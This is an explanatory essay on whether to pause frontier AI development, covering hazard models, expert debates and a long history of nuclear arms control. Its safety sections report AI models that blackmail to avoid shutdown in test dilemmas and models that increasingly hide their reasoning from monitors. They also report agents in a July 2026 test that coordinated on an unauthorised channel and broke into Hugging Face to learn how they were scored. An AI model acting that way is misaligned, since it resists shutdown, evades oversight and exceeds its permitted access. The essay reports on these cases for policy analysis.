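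A faster transition would shorten that period. Kreps also expects general AI to help by forecasting how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If both sides used similar forecasts, they might misread each other less often. She doesn't recommend rushing to build it in secret. Her argument assumes that governments can follow one another's progress, for example through published tests and the amount of compute companies use.

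Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that speed itself is the problem. Companies that used to hold back a finished model for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if competitors do. Better testing methods could explain part of the shorter schedule, but Brundage thinks competition is also partly responsible.

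The editors of the collection ask whether competition would destroy the openness that Kreps's argument requires. It probably would, at least in part, because a government that reveals its progress helps its rival to catch up. Kreps admits that this gives each side a reason to hide its progress. She also assumed that full general AI was 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying could remove decades of uncertainty. If it is only a few years away, her case is weaker, because there is much less uncertainty to remove and much less time to make the technology safe. The arrival of general AI would not end the uncertainty either, since governments would immediately start to wonder who was closest to superintelligence.

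Kreps's best point is that a long delay with no inspections could be very tense, because each side would suspect the other of cheating. This is a good reason to combine delay with openness, which Fudenberg and Koh's models also support, but a weak reason to go faster.

### What the leaders believe

The payoffs in a game-theoretic model are inputs. In the example above, permanent racing breaks down when the hazard is 0.3 a year and pacing cannot last when it is 0.04, but game theory provides no way to determine which figure is right, or how much worse it would be for one country to win than another. People who agree about every theorem here can still disagree about delay because they assume different payoffs.

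Leaders' behaviour depends on the risk they believe in, even if the true risk is different. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, as Fudenberg and Koh report. Taken at face value, these answers put both men in the middle row of the table, where each would stop if he could be sure of the others. But they are weak evidence, because a chief executive gives up nothing by favouring a pause that depends on everyone else. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer, since both sides there also prefer a joint pause to a race.

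Even sincere leaders may be wrong, and the most optimistic one has the most influence on the launch date. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of mistakenly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one will launch it. Adding careful developers lowers that chance only if they can stop a mistaken developer or persuade it to wait.

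## What extra time buys in safety

Delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if people use the time to make AI safer. Experts disagree widely about how much that work could achieve. Some think one extra year would help a great deal, while others think even decades of the current kind of research would not be enough.

### One year, many years or a very long halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models reveal a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. An extra year or two before models become critically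 capable could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

Amodei is probably right that a pause now would teach researchers more than a pause in 2023 would have, but the comparison with bacteria overstates the difference. Chatbots still depend on training with human ratings, a method that researchers developed on models weaker than those of 2023. Governments could also have used a 2023 pause to write laws and set up testing institutes, neither of which requires strong models.

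In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop or pause and says that the right choices could make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, he thinks such a slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

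Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that present methods cannot work, however carefully companies apply them, because developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system scores well, and nobody knows what aims those numbers produce. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had many children, yet people went on to invent sugar-free sweeteners and contraception. A system that did well in training could likewise pursue aims its developers never intended.

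Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers get only one try. Developers can test a method on systems too weak to take over, but it then has to work on the first system that is strong enough, because a failure would leave nobody to correct it. They compare this with space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch and have often lost despite years of testing. They therefore want a worldwide halt until people understand the problem far better, and suggest that biotechnology might one day make people intelligent enough to solve it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants development to stop. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down a little when the only safe choice is to stop.

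The argument about a single try is a good reason to doubt that tests on weak systems can settle whether a far stronger one would be safe. It is a much weaker reason to think that such tests teach nothing useful, since engineers learn a lot about space probes by testing them on the ground. How much of this knowledge would carry over to a far stronger system is an open question, and the answer largely determines how long a delay would have to be to be useful.

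### What a month of pause is worth

In Gan's model, a month of pause reduces the total hazard by about

mA − w.

- m is the learning rate, the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces every later hazard.
- A is the hazard still ahead, added up over the rest of the development period.
- w is the monthly hazard of standing still, because the AI models already in use remain dangerous during the pause.

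Gan applies this to the AI Futures Project's example of 18 months at full speed, where a 75% chance of catastrophe means a total hazard of 1.386. Gan sets m at 0.086 a month, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and w at only 0.002, because the first model is still fairly weak. The first month of pause then reduces total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 72%.

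Each further month removes a little less hazard because less remains. Twelve months remove about 0.875 in total, leaving a hazard of 0.511 and a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Gan chose the 8.3% learning rate, which nobody has measured, because it leads from the AI Futures Project's 75% to its 40%. Both of those figures are the group's own illustrative judgments, and the 40% described the effect of American regulation, which Gan treats as equivalent to a year's pause. His calculation is therefore no evidence that a year would help this much, but it is useful because readers can substitute other learning rates. The table does this, assuming that each rate stays constant throughout the pause.

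| Later hazard removed by each month of pause | Risk after a one-year pause | Pause needed to reduce the risk to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 17% | 1.3 years |
| 8.3% | 40% | 2.8 years |
| 4.2% | 57% | 6.3 years |
| 0.9% | 72% | Impossible |
| 0% | 76% | Impossible |

Amodei's hopes for a year or two are realistic only if the rate is near the top of the table. Lifland's "many years" would fit a rate around the middle, and Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put present methods at the bottom. At the lowest two rates, a pause can never bring the risk down to 10%. At 0.9%, research slowly lowers the risk, but over a long enough pause the AI models already in use would add more than 0.25 to the total hazard, and keeping the risk to 10% allows a total of only about 0.1. At 0%, a pause only adds danger, which is why people who expect nothing from present methods ask for an indefinite halt and a different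 kind of research.

The value of a pause also depends on how companies use the compute it frees from building stronger models. If they put all their compute into serving customers, including what they normally use for safety research, Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows half as fast, and a year's pause leaves a 57% risk. If they move the freed compute into safety research, knowledge grows about twice as fast and the risk falls to 15%. Adding more compute beyond that helps much less. In the model, raising safety research's share of a company's compute from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, partly because researchers learn some things by observing AI models in use. If this is roughly right, even the enormous safety budgets that Jones calculated could replace only part of a delay.

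### What researchers have learned from present models

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would stop Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from behaving this way.

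They first tried the obvious method, training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

They then trained the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This worked just as well with about 1/28 of the training text, although the conversations looked nothing like the test. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. Training directly on dilemmas similar to the test had improved the test score without reducing bad behaviour in separate audits.

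These results support Amodei's case for studying present models. The failures appeared when AI models began to act as agents, so researchers could hardly have found them in the chatbots of 2023. Anthropic then made real progress within about a year. But anyone who judged by the test score alone would have greatly overestimated how fast researchers were learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

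Kutasov and colleagues found training that carried over to new situations, but could try it only on existing models. No experiment has tested whether such training would still work in a system able to overpower its developers, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

Safety methods can also stop working as AI improves. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduces its May 2026 report, based on 25 interviews with experts, about how such oversight could weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AI models increasingly solve hard problems without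 writing down their reasoning, and they are getting better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved, which makes oversight more important.

This is a good reason to slow down before the existing methods fail. It also makes the benefits of an early pause less certain, because researchers might spend the year perfecting a form of oversight that is useless for the next generation of AI models.

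### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents together achieved things that none could have managed alone. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

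The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei nevertheless calls it one of the two things that convinced him to slow down. The other was the speed at which AI now helps to build better AI. He thinks a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe, and he fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That forecast is a guess, and one incident is weak evidence of how often such things will happen. But he reports milder incidents at other companies, including his own, and AISI had one during its testing.

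The incident gives safety researchers a real failure to study, which they didn't have in 2023. It also shows that pausing the release of AI models would not remove the danger from them, because the agents were taking a test inside a company and no customer was using them.

### Early or late

In Gan's main example, the best time to pause is at the start. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months, when AI models become stronger very quickly. Pausing at the start adds little risk because the first model is fairly harmless, and what researchers learn then makes every later step safer. By the end, keeping the strongest model in use carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month. A month of pause has a value of 0.117 at the start and a negative value from about month 16.

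Bostrom's two-phase model instead supports pausing late, when researchers can study general AI itself before anyone deploys it. The AI Futures Project also argued in August 2026 that time is worth more late in the process, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. This view has some support from the experiment IFP described, in which Anthropic's models made far more progress on a safety problem than human researchers did.

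Gan tests two reasons a later pause could be better. Safety research might become more productive as AI improves, or knowledge gained from early models might become less useful for later ones. The table shows the results for a one-year pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to start | Risk with a pause at the start | Risk with a pause in the best month |
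|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only when both changes happen, and even then by just three percentage points. Losing half the early knowledge does far more harm than choosing the wrong month.

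Bostrom reaches a different answer mainly because he assumes a much bigger increase in productivity. In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year before general AI exists and by 70% a year immediately afterwards, a 23-fold increase in the learning rate. Four months of work would remove less than 2% of the risk at the slower rate and about a third at the faster one. If the increase is close to that large, a late pause is clearly better.

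He also assumes that an undeployed system does no harm while researchers study it. The July incident makes this hard to accept. Keeping a much stronger system inside a company during a late pause would require far better security than OpenAI had that month, so some of the work has to be done before the pause.

A late pause would also be difficult to time. In Gan's example, capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months. A government that decided to act in month 15 and needed three months to do so would be too late. With a fairly loose limit on monthly risk and the assumptions in the last row of the table, a one-year pause keeps the risk below the limit only if it starts between month 13.5 and month 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little knowledge of lasting use, and a later one begins after the risk has exceeded the limit.

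Slowing down late can be worse than doing nothing. One proposal would let companies use only older AI models in their research, which slows progress most when it is fastest. Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the risk of catastrophe by 17 percentage points, because companies would spend longer with the most dangerous models. Rules that move compute into safety research early reduce the risk under a much wider range of assumptions.

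Politics also affects when a pause should start. Bostrom warns that people might find an early pause pointless and then refuse another when it would do more good. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about an agreement. A pause at lower levels of capability also leaves rivals with less to copy or steal. Overall, the case for starting early seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on a government recognising the right month and acting on it. But a government that used up all its delay at the start would have none left for studying the first dangerous system.

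### The jump when a pause ends

Compute keeps growing during most kinds of pause, which creates an overhang. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After a one-year pause at the start, a company would have four times as much compute and could do capability research twice as fast. The remaining development would take about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the strongest system by only about five months.

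In his model, the overhang makes people safer. Even if researchers learn nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to about 70%, because the company later spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause in which they learn nothing increases the risk only if it begins after about month 13.

This result depends on Gan's assumption that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it faster. Suppose instead that the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed. The faster steps after the pause would then add about 0.29 to the total hazard, while the shorter exposure would subtract only about 0.17, so the risk would rise to about 78%. But about a month of safety research at the rate in Gan's 40% case would offset the increase. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause only if the pause teaches people very little.

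There is little historical evidence about jumps in capability after deliberate pauses. Perhaps the closest case is the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. Weapons laboratories kept working on designs during the pause. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history.

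AI itself has made a sudden jump by drawing on unused resources. In 2012 a program called AlexNet cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from about 26% to about 15%. It combined a decades-old approach with a large new collection of labelled pictures and graphics chips developed for video games. Nobody had paused AI research, but a small team was able to make this jump because much of what it needed already existed.

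Such jumps seem to be uncommon. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts searched a few dozen historical trends and found ten sudden advances that each equalled at least a century of earlier progress. They included the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was far larger than any earlier ship, and the first atomic bombs. Neither followed a pause. These cases are not a reliable basis for estimating how far AI would jump after a year's delay.

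The size of an overhang depends on what a pause stops. Lifland estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Researchers would keep finding better methods and use them in the postponed run. A pause that also covered capabilities research would gain more time and leave a smaller overhang, but inspectors would find it harder to check, since much of that research looks like ordinary software work.

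### Using the spare compute for safety

An overhang is dangerous mainly if companies use it to go faster. Gan proposes that they spend a year putting all their compute into safety research and then develop AI at the original speed, twelve months late. Because compute quadruples during that year, each stage of development takes only an eighth of their compute instead of half, which leaves the rest for more safety research.

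With the learning rate from the 40% case, this plan reduces the risk of catastrophe to 2%. But customers would receive no AI services for 30 months and would lose 13% of their value over five years. In a milder version, companies spend seven and a half months only on safety research, then divide their compute among development, safety and customers. Customers lose about 4% over five years, and the risk is 8%. Both versions assume that early knowledge remains useful for the strongest models, and that companies do not use their spare compute to catch up.

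Even with such a plan, there may not be enough time. Gan considers a limit of about 1.6% hazard per company per month. Without any safety research, the strongest model's hazard would be 57 times the combined limit for three companies, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving would take at least 2.9 months even if every chip were used for safety research, so the whole reduction would take at least about 17 months.

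Gan assumes that the leading country can delay by a year without being overtaken, which gives it 30 months to develop the strongest model and make it safe. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule can meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline. The leading country would then have to accept more danger, risk losing its lead, or persuade its rivals to slow down too.

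## How nuclear weapons were raced for and then controlled

Nuclear weapons were an earlier technology that each government feared its rivals would get first. The Americans raced mainly against a German bomb project that hardly existed. The first attempt at international control failed completely. Later attempts worked much better than many people in the 1960s expected, though the world was also lucky.

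### The attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one atom set off reactions in others. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected he wanted to make money.

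The danger became much more real in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Szilard, now in New York, asked his colleague Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted it. By early April 1939, several American laboratories and two prominent British physicists had agreed to do the same.

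Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted everyone would keep such an agreement, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money. A news release had also wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the key result. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each split atom releases three to four neutrons, which is enough for a chain reaction (the true figure is about 2.5). Their paper led to official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

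Weart's view that Szilard came "within an inch of success" seems too generous, because the idea of a chain reaction was so obvious that it would not have stayed secret for long. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of one another once they knew about fission.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when the discoveries it covered were harder to make. Fermi's team found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Szilard got the result withheld. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper that in effect described how to make plutonium. By the summer, a committee of physicists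 was screening all American papers on fission without government help.

Scientists can therefore keep dangerous details to themselves when they are few, frightened and able to reach every journal editor. But their secrecy mainly slowed America's rivals, since the Americans went on using what they knew. According to Ord, it also alerted Soviet scientists, who in 1940 noticed that well-known names had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

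### A race that one side had left

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. The Germans did know this, but at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

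By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the next three years, so more than 99% of the spending came after Germany had dropped out of the race.

The Allies learned this slowly. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress, though the Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the discovery to the summer of 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Ord finds it surprising that the Allies had done so little spying on a project they greatly feared.

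Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944 because he had joined only to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Other scientists stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use it.

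The decision to start the Manhattan Project still looks reasonable. German scientists had discovered fission, and the country had excellent physicists. If the Allies had wrongly assumed that Germany was not building a bomb, Hitler could have ended up with the only atomic bombs. Continuing after 1944 needs a different justification. Groves wanted proof that no German bomb existed, and nobody could supply it until Germany surrendered. A government that demands such proof will stay in a race for as long as its rival keeps any secrets.

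The Americans later made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s their intelligence services expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By 1961 they could find only four, when the United States had about forty. But the Americans had also underestimated the Soviet Union. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that within three months of 1945 Groves gave three different estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. One of them was ten years, but it took four. Rivals do sometimes race, so good intelligence about them is very valuable, and the Allies gathered very little of it before spending a fortune on the bomb.

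### Would a later bomb have been better?

If the United States had continued at its 1941 pace, the war would probably have ended without an atomic bomb, and the first one might have come in the 1950s. Some people think an agreement to control it would have been easier to reach then. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors might have accepted inspectors he would have kept out. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the first attempts to control the bomb, cites a historian's speculation that Soviet policy might have softened if Stalin had died as early as 1945. The Soviet Union would also have had no large American project to copy. By common estimates, spying on that project saved Soviet scientists one or two years.

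If the United States alone had delayed, Stalin might have got the bomb first. The Soviet Union restarted its programme in 1943 with only about 20 scientists and expanded it greatly after Hiroshima. Without Hiroshima it would probably have moved more slowly, but nobody can be sure that it would have stopped.

The war with Japan might also have gone on longer. *What if Hiroshima and Nagasaki never happened*, by Sky History, quotes the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's view that the United States might then have let the Soviet Union occupy part of the Japanese island of Hokkaido. It also mentions the theory that the horror of the two bombings created a lasting taboo against nuclear weapons. On that theory, if the bomb had come later, it might first have been used in a war such as Korea, perhaps by both sides and in much larger numbers.

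According to Zaidi and Dafoe, governments considered radical forms of control because the bomb was so spectacular and a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics. This is the best reply to the argument for a later bomb. If the bomb had emerged gradually from peacetime laboratories in 1955, the Soviet government might have been more reasonable, but there might also have been much less public demand for control.

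Nobody can settle whether a later bomb would have been better. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) warns that history is chaotic and that we can't know what would have followed from changing one variable. The case for a later bomb is plausible only if the delay would have lasted past Stalin's death and slowed the Soviet bomb program too.

The hydrogen bomb offered a better opportunity to hold back. Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, finds the debate over building it more interesting than the one over Hiroshima, because there was very little debate in 1945. In 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Fermi and another member suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge would have needed few inspectors, since other countries could detect a large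 test from far away. President Truman ordered the programme anyway. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a true one in 1955. Soviet scientists had begun their own research before Truman's decision, so American restraint might have achieved nothing, but the United States would have lost little by proposing the pledge.

### A plan for an international owner

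In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb would start an arms race. According to Gizmodo, they asked the president either to demonstrate the weapon on a deserted island or to keep it secret. The government did neither. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had also failed to persuade Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks. Bohr left their meeting thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

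For a few months after the war, the American government seriously considered international control of nuclear weapons. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, asked a group of experts led by Oppenheimer to design a system. The experts doubted that inspections could work while countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, because the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. So they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and carry out all dangerous work itself. Any country caught running an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for.

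The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no country would gain a big advantage by seizing the ones on its territory if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. The plan's one serious technical flaw was that it relied on "denaturing", an unreliable way of treating reactor fuel so that nobody could easily make bombs from it.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the plan so that countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. His version also let private companies keep most mining and refining, and it began with a survey of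 Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed first and relied on Soviet promises.

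In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the haggling continued until the first Soviet test in 1949. The number of atomic bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### Why the talks failed

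Baruch is easy to blame because he knew little about atomic energy, appointed friends who knew no more, and rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy". He also fought hardest over the veto, which mattered little because if a great power had broken the agreement, the others could have gone to war with or without a vote.

Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. The two sides could not find a safe order of steps. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, said the Soviet Union held only two cards in the talks, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

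Inspections posed a similar problem. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb, and Stalin regarded foreign inspectors as a threat in themselves. Political scientists call this the trade-off between transparency and security. The trade-off is worse when one side is far ahead, because the weaker side has more to lose by revealing how weak it is.

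Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take such risks. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb by August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and would keep their monopoly for years. Groves likened Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to an automobile. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

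The nuclear arms race is one case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American one. It still gives a good reason to doubt that fear alone produces agreement, because leaders on both sides believed nuclear weapons could destroy cities, yet built as many as they could.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Control became possible once governments settled for a more limited goal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, left existing arsenals alone and tried to stop other countries from building their own. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and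 a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on this treaty at the height of the Cold War because it restrained other countries. Neither superpower wanted West Germany or dozens of smaller states to have the bomb, and they gave up very little under it.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries, but in 2026 there are only nine. Five countries had tested a bomb by 1964. Since then, only Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons and kept them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. About 190 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the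 only one that has left it to build a bomb.

The treaty was only one reason that fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had forecast. His forecast was a warning, and it may have been too high even without a treaty. Many countries never wanted a bomb or could not afford one. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to abandon secret programmes. But the treaty helped these other methods work by giving cautious governments a way to reassure their neighbours and giving everyone else an agreed rule to enforce.

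No agreement has ever stopped a great power that was determined to have the bomb.

### How inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether countries keep their promises. It can do this because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large and unusual plants. In their chapter of the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast these visible, specialised plants with AI, whose civilian and military uses are closely intertwined.

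The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a country could make one bomb. It also sets a target for how soon inspectors should notice if that much goes missing. The target is shorter for material that a country could turn into a weapon quickly.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
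| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors take a plant's opening stock of nuclear material, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with the closing stock. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". They also check the operator's records against their own measurements, and they seal containers and install cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits.

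Counting works well for fuel rods but badly for liquids and powders. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel can handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year. If the typical measurement error is 1%, the yearly account could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without anyone cheating. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of catching a theft and accept a false alarm 5% of the time could then detect only losses of about 264 kg (3.3 × 80 kg) or more. Cameras and more frequent counts reduce the problem, and the IAEA's job is much easier because few such plants exist.

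### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991 inspectors checked only what a country had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, but Iraq was secretly working on a bomb in other buildings there and at other sites. It used electromagnetic separation, an old way of enriching uranium that had taken a quarter of the Manhattan Project's budget and that few experts expected anyone to use again. The world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

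The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take dust samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. Most members have accepted it. Better inspections don't help if governments ignore the findings. In early 2003 inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway and found no such programme.

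Inspectors found that North Korea had understated its plutonium work, but the governments behind them failed to stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once. The IAEA found from its samples that this had happened more than once. North Korea refused further inspections and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Outside experts now estimate that it has about fifty warheads. No government had been willing to risk a war on the Korean peninsula to stop it, and China did not want the regime to fall.

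Iran falls between the two cases. It hid an enrichment plant until opponents of the government exposed it in 2002. In a 2015 deal it accepted strict limits and unusually close inspection, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then broke the limits one by one, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. About 42 kg of uranium at that level contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, so the stock was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran had already done more than nine-tenths of the work needed to enrich it to the 90% typical of weapons.

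Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. Iran restricted inspections, and UN sanctions returned in September. At the start of 2026 the IAEA still could not verify where the uranium was. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it also left inspectors knowing much less about the programme and probably strengthened the case inside Iran for having a weapon.

### Tests and arsenals

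The easiest agreements have been the ones that countries could check from a distance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them. It left out underground tests, which continued for decades, because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three.

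A complete test ban followed in 1996 but has never taken effect, because it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its earlier ratification. Most countries have behaved as if it were in force. Only North Korea has carried out a known nuclear explosion since 1998, and a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of its tests. This restraint may not last. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, although his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

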